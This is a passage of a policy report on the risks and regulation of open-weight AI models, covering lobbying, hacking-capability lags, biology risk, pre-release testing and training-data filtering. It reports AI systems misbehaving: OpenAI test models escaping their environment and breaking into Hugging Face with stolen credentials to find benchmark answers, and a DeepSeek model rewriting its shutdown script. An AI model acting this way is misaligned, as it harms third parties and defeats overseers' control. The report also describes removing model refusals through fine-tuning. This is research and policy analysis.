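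Meta seems to oppose restrictions because it values being free to choose whether to publish its weights. If its only reason were a commitment to open models, its opposition should have weakened when it closed its best one. Publishing weights can attract developers to a company that is behind, while keeping them private makes more sense when the company's model is ahead or it wants to charge for it. A rule on open releases would take away the option to publish, even in years when Meta wasn't using it. This is an interpretation of Meta's conduct, and the worry about safety that Zuckerberg stated in 2025 may have been sincere.

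### Lobbying

AI companies are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

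The totals don't show how much of this went on open models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists some of the subjects that companies disclosed for the second quarter:

- Anthropic, which spent nearly $2 million, reported lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.
- OpenAI spent $1.2 million, and its subjects included copyright, cloud infrastructure and privacy.
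- Meta spent $5.99 million, with child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy among its main concerns.

Open-weight models are not on the list, but the list is incomplete, and a broad heading such as "safety standards" could easily include them. The quarter also ended on June 30, more than two weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and the argument over open weights became urgent.

### Election money

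The election spending went mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated the AI super PACs' spending, which totaled $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

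Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Anthropic's contribution therefore shouldn't count as campaign spending, but it still supports the network's wider political work.

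The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two fifths of it on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters wanted light regulation. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle.

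Open-weight models don't seem to have been a campaign issue. The main link was indirect, through RAISE, which the AI Alliance had opposed partly because of its effect on open developers. The donors didn't split over open and closed models either. Brockman, whose company sells closed models, was on the same side as two investors in open ones, and Anthropic's chief executive was on the other. They disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether states could write them. Voters had other worries about AI, and on election day they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

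### What a motive can show

A company's commercial motive is a good reason to check its claims, and sometimes a reason to give its endorsement little weight. Suppose a closed laboratory would warn about open weights with 90% probability if they were dangerous and 80% if they weren't, because the warning helps its business either way. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that open weights were dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 53% after hearing the warning. The same reasoning applies to a chipmaker's assurance that open models are safe. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight, such as Amodei's rejection of a ban on Chinese models or Huang's remark that models should pass a rigorous evaluation.

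When a company's position matches its commercial interests, either may have come first. Nvidia was selling chips long before anyone argued about open weights, so its business probably shaped its position. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, then built a company that keeps its models closed. Their beliefs may have shaped the business, which now gives them a financial reason to keep those beliefs.

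A company's commercial motive doesn't make its argument wrong. Released weights cannot be recalled, whether Anthropic or Microsoft points it out, and any researcher with the files can measure how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. Self-interest matters most when outsiders have to take a company's word. For example, Anthropic holds the account records that would best show whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, and Amazon chose the benchmarks on which Ergo looked strong.

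## How much risk does publishing weights add?

Outside testers have partly measured how dangerous open-weight models are. These models reach a given level of hacking ability roughly four to seven months after the best closed models, and they usually have weak safeguards. There is much less evidence that this has led to serious harm, and even less evidence on biology. Nearly all the evidence concerns Chinese models, so the risk that an American release adds depends heavily on what people can already download from Chinese companies.

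### What to compare a release with

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this debate its standard measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging open releases by marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In the method Kapoor and colleagues propose, an analyst first names a specific threat and works out how serious it already is, given closed models, search engines and existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open weights make it worse and asks how easily defenders could respond. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps and so couldn't show whether open models added any risk. NTIA also assessed the added risk of open weights in its July 2024 report. The method still applies, although the models of early 2024 are long out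 of date.

A new release adds very little risk if people can already download an equally good model, and more if only a monitored closed model could do the same. Judging each release by this marginal risk leaves a loophole for small improvements. Suppose criminals do $100 million of damage a year with the models they can already download, and a slightly better release would raise this to $110 million. A regulator might reasonably allow it. But if ten companies in turn each add $10 million, the damage doubles, although no single release looked important. The regulator therefore also needs some limit on the total.

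### How far open models trail on hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind frontier models in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

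The lower figure comes from 70 separate exercises. The easiest are ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than exercises. The networks also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded company.

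In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the lag by combining several benchmarks into one score. Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

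The two estimates are closer than they look. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, but Epoch counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for more than a month. Epoch's lag would be about five months by AISI's method.

The lag seems to have stayed about the same since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks, and neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

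| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, separate exercises | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October, combined score | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, counted back from October |
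| AISI, December, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This probably affects Epoch's combined score more than AISI's own exercises.

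A regulator can use the lag to estimate how long hospitals and utilities have to prepare once a closed model gains a dangerous skill. But the lag is a poor guide to the next big jump. AISI warned in July that its figure didn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The regulator also can't use the lag to estimate how much damage will follow, which depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended. AISI says its results can't be extended to abilities other than hacking.

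### From Mythos Preview to an open equivalent

Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how the estimate works. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own.

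AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from April 7, puts an open-weight equivalent between August 7 and November 7, 2026. Epoch's estimate puts it between October 7 and November 7. Neither figure existed in April, when someone planning with the 2025 lag of six to ten months would have expected the open model between October 2026 and February 2027.

GLM-5.3 arrived early in the window. Zhipu announced it in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public by mid-September. Fasano and colleagues then found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help.

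It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 was a full equivalent. Epoch gives it 160 points and Mythos Preview 165. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Zhipu's own tests, which compare GLM-5.3 with the later Mythos 5. The two were level at finding flaws (84.5% and 83.8%), but GLM-5.3 was well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, which removed most of the doubt about whether open models in general could match it.

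The estimate therefore worked in this case, although one success doesn't make it reliable. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access also used the time for defense, finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. NTIA had hoped governments and companies would use the "policymaking runway" this way, but here a private company chose who got the head start.

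### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the most detailed public case of AI on both sides of an attack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to attack software (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters it uses on its public services.

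After escaping from the test environment, the models used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face and look for solutions to the benchmark.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source of the intrusion. It reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) explains that the models also reached five customer datasets.

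Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its usual monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. It turned to GLM-5.2 afterwards, when closed models had refused to analyze the attack logs. With GLM-5.2, it reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

The attackers were closed models, so the incident isn't an example of open weights causing harm. But OpenAI had removed most of these models' safeguards, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model. OpenAI concluded in a later technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack, but nobody can count on such guardrails when a stranger runs a downloaded model.

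The case for open models as defensive tools is stronger, but limited. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which relaxes restrictions for approved defenders. If OpenAI had done so before July, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis, though using a hosted model would have meant sending the stolen credentials to an outside company.

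### Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

The July letter's signatories expect broad access to help defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers. Defenders have one clear advantage in computer security: attackers can't use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. AI makes it much easier to find flaws to fix. eWeek reports that Zhipu lists 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Zhipu argues small security teams and open-source developers should also have AI tools for finding flaws.

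Closed models can also provide this benefit, at least to organizations their owners select. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that its search for bugs changed dramatically within a few months. It credits more capable models and its own better methods for directing them.

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers time to study the fix and work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in an offline environment. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the researchers couldn't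 do the same with Chrome but thought better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

Mozilla's repairs, however good, can help attackers until users install them. A company that runs its own website can install a fix the same day, but the owner of a home router may never install one. Open models therefore probably help defenders most where updates are fast and attackers most where updates are slow.

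Price and privacy also matter to criminals. AISI estimated that a full attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and cost about $42 per successful attack. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such models could change criminal hacking because gangs can run them privately and use them for many parts of an attack.

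In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) compares the more pessimistic predictions with what happened. Earlier that autumn, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures then strained emergency security teams, in what people in the industry called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his view, but was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

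The flaws disclosed in October are ambiguous evidence. Attackers could have used each one, but somebody had also reported it, and the number of flaws doesn't show whether open or closed models found them. So far the evidence fits Lambert's idea of faster attacks and repairs better than it fits a collapse of security. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to judge the effect of a stronger model.

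### Biology

Amodei's argument about biology in Anthropic's July statement is mainly about time. A vaccine takes years, and the human body can't be patched the way software can. If models really can help people make a dangerous virus quickly, his claim that attackers have the advantage is convincing.

It is less certain how much models help. The best evidence for concern comes from tests of knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting experiments. Open models don't seem far behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use ones, which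 have both peaceful and harmful applications.

The best evidence against added risk comes from a laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025 and tested novices, not trained biologists.

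An AI-assisted pandemic could be very rare and still matter, so the lack of a known case is little reassurance. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack by one in 100,000, and the attack would kill 10 million people, the release would add 100 expected deaths a year. Regulators would almost certainly see no attack for decades, whether or not the estimate was right, so they have to rely on laboratory trials and tests of models. These don't yet show how much an open-weight model helps someone capable of using it.

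### Recorded misuse

The best-documented case of deliberate misuse involves Claude, a closed model. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used it for a large espionage campaign. Booz Allen, a defense contractor that sells cybersecurity services, describes the campaign in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) as the first of its kind that AI conducted almost entirely.

The record of attacks using open models is less clear. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But an agent is software built around a model, and the software can be open-source even when the model is closed. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get GLM-5.2 to help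 them, which is evidence of interest but not of damage.

Misuse is easier to detect when it involves a closed model. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because it could see what its customers were doing, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't see how people use it. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with each kind of model, and investigators identify the model in half of the attacks that used closed models but only one in 20 of those that used open ones. The public record would then include 50 attacks with closed models and five with open ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the small number of confirmed cases involving open weights doesn't show that they are safe or that closed models are misused more.

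### What an American release adds

The evidence on hacking is mostly about GLM and Kimi because they were the most capable open-weight models. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable ones are Chinese. Epoch published its ranking the day after Meta released Muse Spark Open, and Amazon's Ergo came out more than six weeks later. The results for the Chinese models show what open weights can make possible, but they don't show how well Ergo can hack.

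If Ergo is no better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, publishing Ergo gives criminals little they don't already have, since they are unlikely to care where a model comes from. But a security team at an American bank may care a great deal, because its managers or customers may not accept a Chinese model. Publishing an American model of equal ability could therefore help defenders more than attackers.

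This changes if an American company publishes a model that is clearly better at hacking than any other open model. Attackers would get the new abilities immediately, and defenders would lose some or all of the months in which only closed models had them. If the model were as strong as the best closed ones, defenders could lose the whole four to seven months.

Blocking such a release would have limited benefit because, if recent trends continue, a Chinese company would publish a similar model within about half a year. That delay could still help in computer security if defenders used it to find and fix flaws, as they did after Mythos Preview. It would help much less in biology if a vaccine takes years to make and distribute.

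## Can a model be tested and made safer before its weights are published?

Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer can learn a good deal about how dangerous it could become, and OpenAI has shown one way to do so. It is harder to make the model safer in a way that lasts after publication. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising method, and it has worked for biology in small models. It is much less certain to work for hacking, or in a model the size of Ergo.

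### A pre-release test, step by step

The developer first chooses which dangers to test for. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek all look at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Meta and DeepSeek also look at loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct a model or shut it down.

Testers can't safely have a model start an epidemic, so they need a harmless task to stand in for each danger. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked biologists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that weren't online. The biologists put a mistake into each procedure, described how the experiment turned out, and asked the model what had gone wrong.

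The tester then runs the model as the developer plans to publish it, with its learned refusals in place, to see what most users would get. Next, the tester alters a copy to find out what a determined user with money and skill could get from the same files. The scores mean little on their own, so the tester gives the same tasks to the best closed models and to models that people can already download. The comparison with downloadable models shows the marginal risk.

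Finally, the developer decides whether to publish the model, retrain it, offer it only as a hosted service, or shelve it. It can also release the model in stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a small group access first, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights later. Zhipu did something similar with GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners use the model before anyone could download it.

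### Why the tester has to alter the model

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have measured its refusals and revealed almost nothing about the model's underlying knowledge.

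Filters outside the model can hide just as much unsafe behavior. The safety organization Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 12% figure applies to DeepSeek's hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

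A closed model can pass a test that an equally capable open-weight model fails, because the company that owns the closed model can keep adding filters and account checks to its service. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, while treating it as highly capable in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so the worry is about a small number of motivated people.

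Researchers largely agree that testers should examine altered copies of a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires it. But there is no standard method. Casper and colleagues point out that results vary with the kind of alteration, the training settings and the data, and that nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones, because an altered copy that can plan a serious attack shows that the danger is real, while one that can't shows only that one team with one budget failed to bring the ability out.

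### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published its study in August 2025, the month it released the two gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They made one version that almost never refused requests, and trained others further to be as good as possible at either biology, with the help of a web browser, or hacking exercises.

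They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model. But when Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss as they had run the other open-weight models, unaltered and without browsing, one of those models was already about as good on most of the tests.

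The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Without hints, every version failed on all the simulated networks, as did o3. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public without advancing the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

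The study's main shortcuts could have skewed its results in opposite directions. OpenAI altered its own model but not the three Chinese ones, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the study used limited training data and basic software tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. OpenAI also ran the study, interpreted it and made the release decision, although it did bring in SecureBio.

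The study is still the best public example of how to do such a test, but its reassuring result is out of date. The gpt-oss models did well on safety largely because they were weak. Their failures at hacking came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Ergo has probably overcome many of these, so it needs its own safety test. It is still far behind the best closed models on very long software tasks, but it scored 20.5 in Amazon's own test of such tasks, against 7.3 for GPT-5.5, a closed model released eight months after gpt-oss.

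### What other American publishers have reported

OpenAI seems to be the only major American publisher of open-weight models to have reported testing maliciously fine-tuned copies of a model before release. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests.

They also checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Five were American: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 3.3. All five American reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only one of the five foreign reports did. Only the gpt-oss report mentioned tests on altered copies, and none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist alteration or releasing it in stages. A developer may have done such work without reporting it.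 Even so, a bank or regulator that relied on the published record would learn how well Gemma 3 writes code but very little about what a hostile user could make it do by altering it.

Meta has published more about its closed models. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and compares the model with Meta's own risk thresholds. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same areas for the next version, which outside developers could use only through Meta's servers. Meta launched both models without publishing their weights. Amazon presented Ergo mainly through its scores in coding, science and office work.

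### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model learns to refuse requests late in training, on top of knowledge it already has. Researchers have tried to make this behavior harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have consistently defeated the best of these methods within several hundred steps (small updates to the weights) of further training, and often within dozens. An attacker has less to recover if the model never learned the dangerous material.

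O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted models with little knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. A program searched every training document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". The researchers kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small language model could then check the rest for worrying content. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

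Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid an older defense, did not undo the effect of filtering.

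Filtering also takes little computation. The full two-stage process used 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The share should be even smaller for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also rises with the number of weights. With the same text and filter, the share would fall to about 0.14% for a model with Inkling's 41 billion active weights. But the same filter may not be good enough, since larger models may learn more from any text it misses.

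The method has several known limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in front of the models, they answered questions about it well. A second defense reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied documents together.
- The tests measured knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and the models were small. Ergo has about 160 times as many weights.
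- Half-measures may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut.
- Filtering suits some dangers better than others. A developer can remove most of virology and still have a good coding model. Hacking and defending a network depend on much of the same knowledge, so a filter that removed one would probably damage the other.

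Filtering's limited effect on hacking matters most for the current debate, because hacking is the danger with the best evidence and customers also want the skill for defense. Filtering is much better suited to Amodei's worry about pandemics.

### Removable modules

Anthropic's July statement mentioned modular training as another possible way to make open-weight models safer. The research behind it appears to be *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic. They wanted to train one model from which the developer could later remove selected abilities.

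The method adds small modules to each layer of an ordinary language model, one for each sensitive subject. The virology module always learns from training text about virology, but the model's shared core learns from that text only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mainly in its own module. The developer can keep that module for approved customers and delete it from everyone else's copy.

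Roland and colleagues measured how much a model had forgotten by comparing it with an ordinary one:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same score ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0 means the model never learned the subject. The main experiments used models of 800 million weights, and the sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and one training run produced five different models, where filtering would have needed five runs. When only half of the training text had subject labels, removing modules brought the sensitive subjects down to a ratio of 0.60, while filtering left them at 0.85. This is useful because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

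But 0.60 is still far from ignorance. It means the model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Some of that ability is general skill with language, and removal became more thorough as the models grew, but the largest had 5 billion weights, less than half a percent as many as Ergo. The researchers also don't know what happens when a developer then trains such a model to follow instructions, as every commercial developer does.

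Their test of whether someone could restore a removed ability was also fairly weak. It used about half a million tokens of further training, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of what they removed.

The method would be more useful to companies that offer both closed and open-weight models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They could train once, keep the virology module for their own service and publish the rest. A startup that publishes everything has no use for the removed module and could get most of the benefit from filtering. Amodei was right to call the research promising, but it doesn't yet give Amazon a way to make a model like Ergo pass a strict test.

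### DeepSeek's release tiers

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of rules that could keep its strongest models from being released for public download. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now review the hosted and downloadable versions of a model separately. It may therefore approve a model as a hosted service but not for download.

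Evaluators test each DeepSeek model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Zhao (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, that they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, they repeat the tests with the service's protections switched off. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the business news outlet Yicai, that they then assign the model a separate tier in each area.

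| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines |

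The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek has promised to hold back a release if the committee finds the risk unacceptable, but no outsider can enforce this. Liu notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

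The tiers are based on marginal risk, so a model's tier depends on what other companies have already published. In June 2026, an open-weight model with Mythos 5's hacking ability would have been in L3. By December, people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking, so a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and would not go to the committee. The standard would loosen each time a less cautious company published a stronger model.

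OpenAI's "High" level doesn't move this way, because it depends on what a model would help a novice do. Meta also uses risk thresholds, along with comparisons to similar models. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk. DeepSeek's red lines are an absolute limit for models in L2 and L3, though apparently less so for models in L1.

DeepSeek's clearest advantage over the American companies is its standing rule for releasing weights. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was more demanding because it trained away the model's learned refusals, which remain when a service's filters are switched off. But OpenAI did this for one release, and publishing the study didn't commit it to repeating the test for the next. An American rule could require both a separate approval for weights, as DeepSeek does, and tests on altered copies of the model, as OpenAI did.

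### What testing would cost a small developer

There doesn't seem to be a published price for testing an open-weight model, but the studies allow a rough estimate. Running existing tests is cheap. AISI paid $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts on each of three simulated networks would cost $1,380.

Altering a small model is also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Inkling has six times as many active weights, so the same amount of training would take roughly 200 chip-hours and cost about $600. The actual cost would be higher, because a model that large has to be spread across many chips and a tester would want to try several alterations. A basic check of hacking and biology might therefore cost a startup a few thousand to a few tens of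 thousands of dollars in computing.

If a study like OpenAI's imitates an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget, it could cost a million dollars. A startup with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 5% of it on testing one model, before paying any staff. Expertise may be harder to buy than computing power. Most startups have none of the help that OpenAI had from its own training specialists, SecureBio, and the twelve biologists who set a human baseline for one of the tests.

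The basic check costs less than the full study, which is an argument for using it to screen models. A small developer could run only the basic check if its model was clearly weaker than those already available. Only a model near or above the strongest open-weight one would need the expensive study. Public money could pay for shared tests, which the signatories of the July letter already want. Hedlin goes further and proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars to buying American open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. That would give developers a commercial reason to do this work, which they mostly lack now.

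### Which parts of a testing mandate would work now

Congress could already require developers to test whether their most capable models can help with hacking or biological weapons before uploading the weights. Developers would have to include versions without filters or refusals, and compare the results with those of named models available on a given date. They would also have to report how much they spent trying to bring out dangerous abilities, because finding none after spending $600 is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after spending a million dollars. OpenAI has done nearly all of this once. The government would probably have to help startups with the biology tests.

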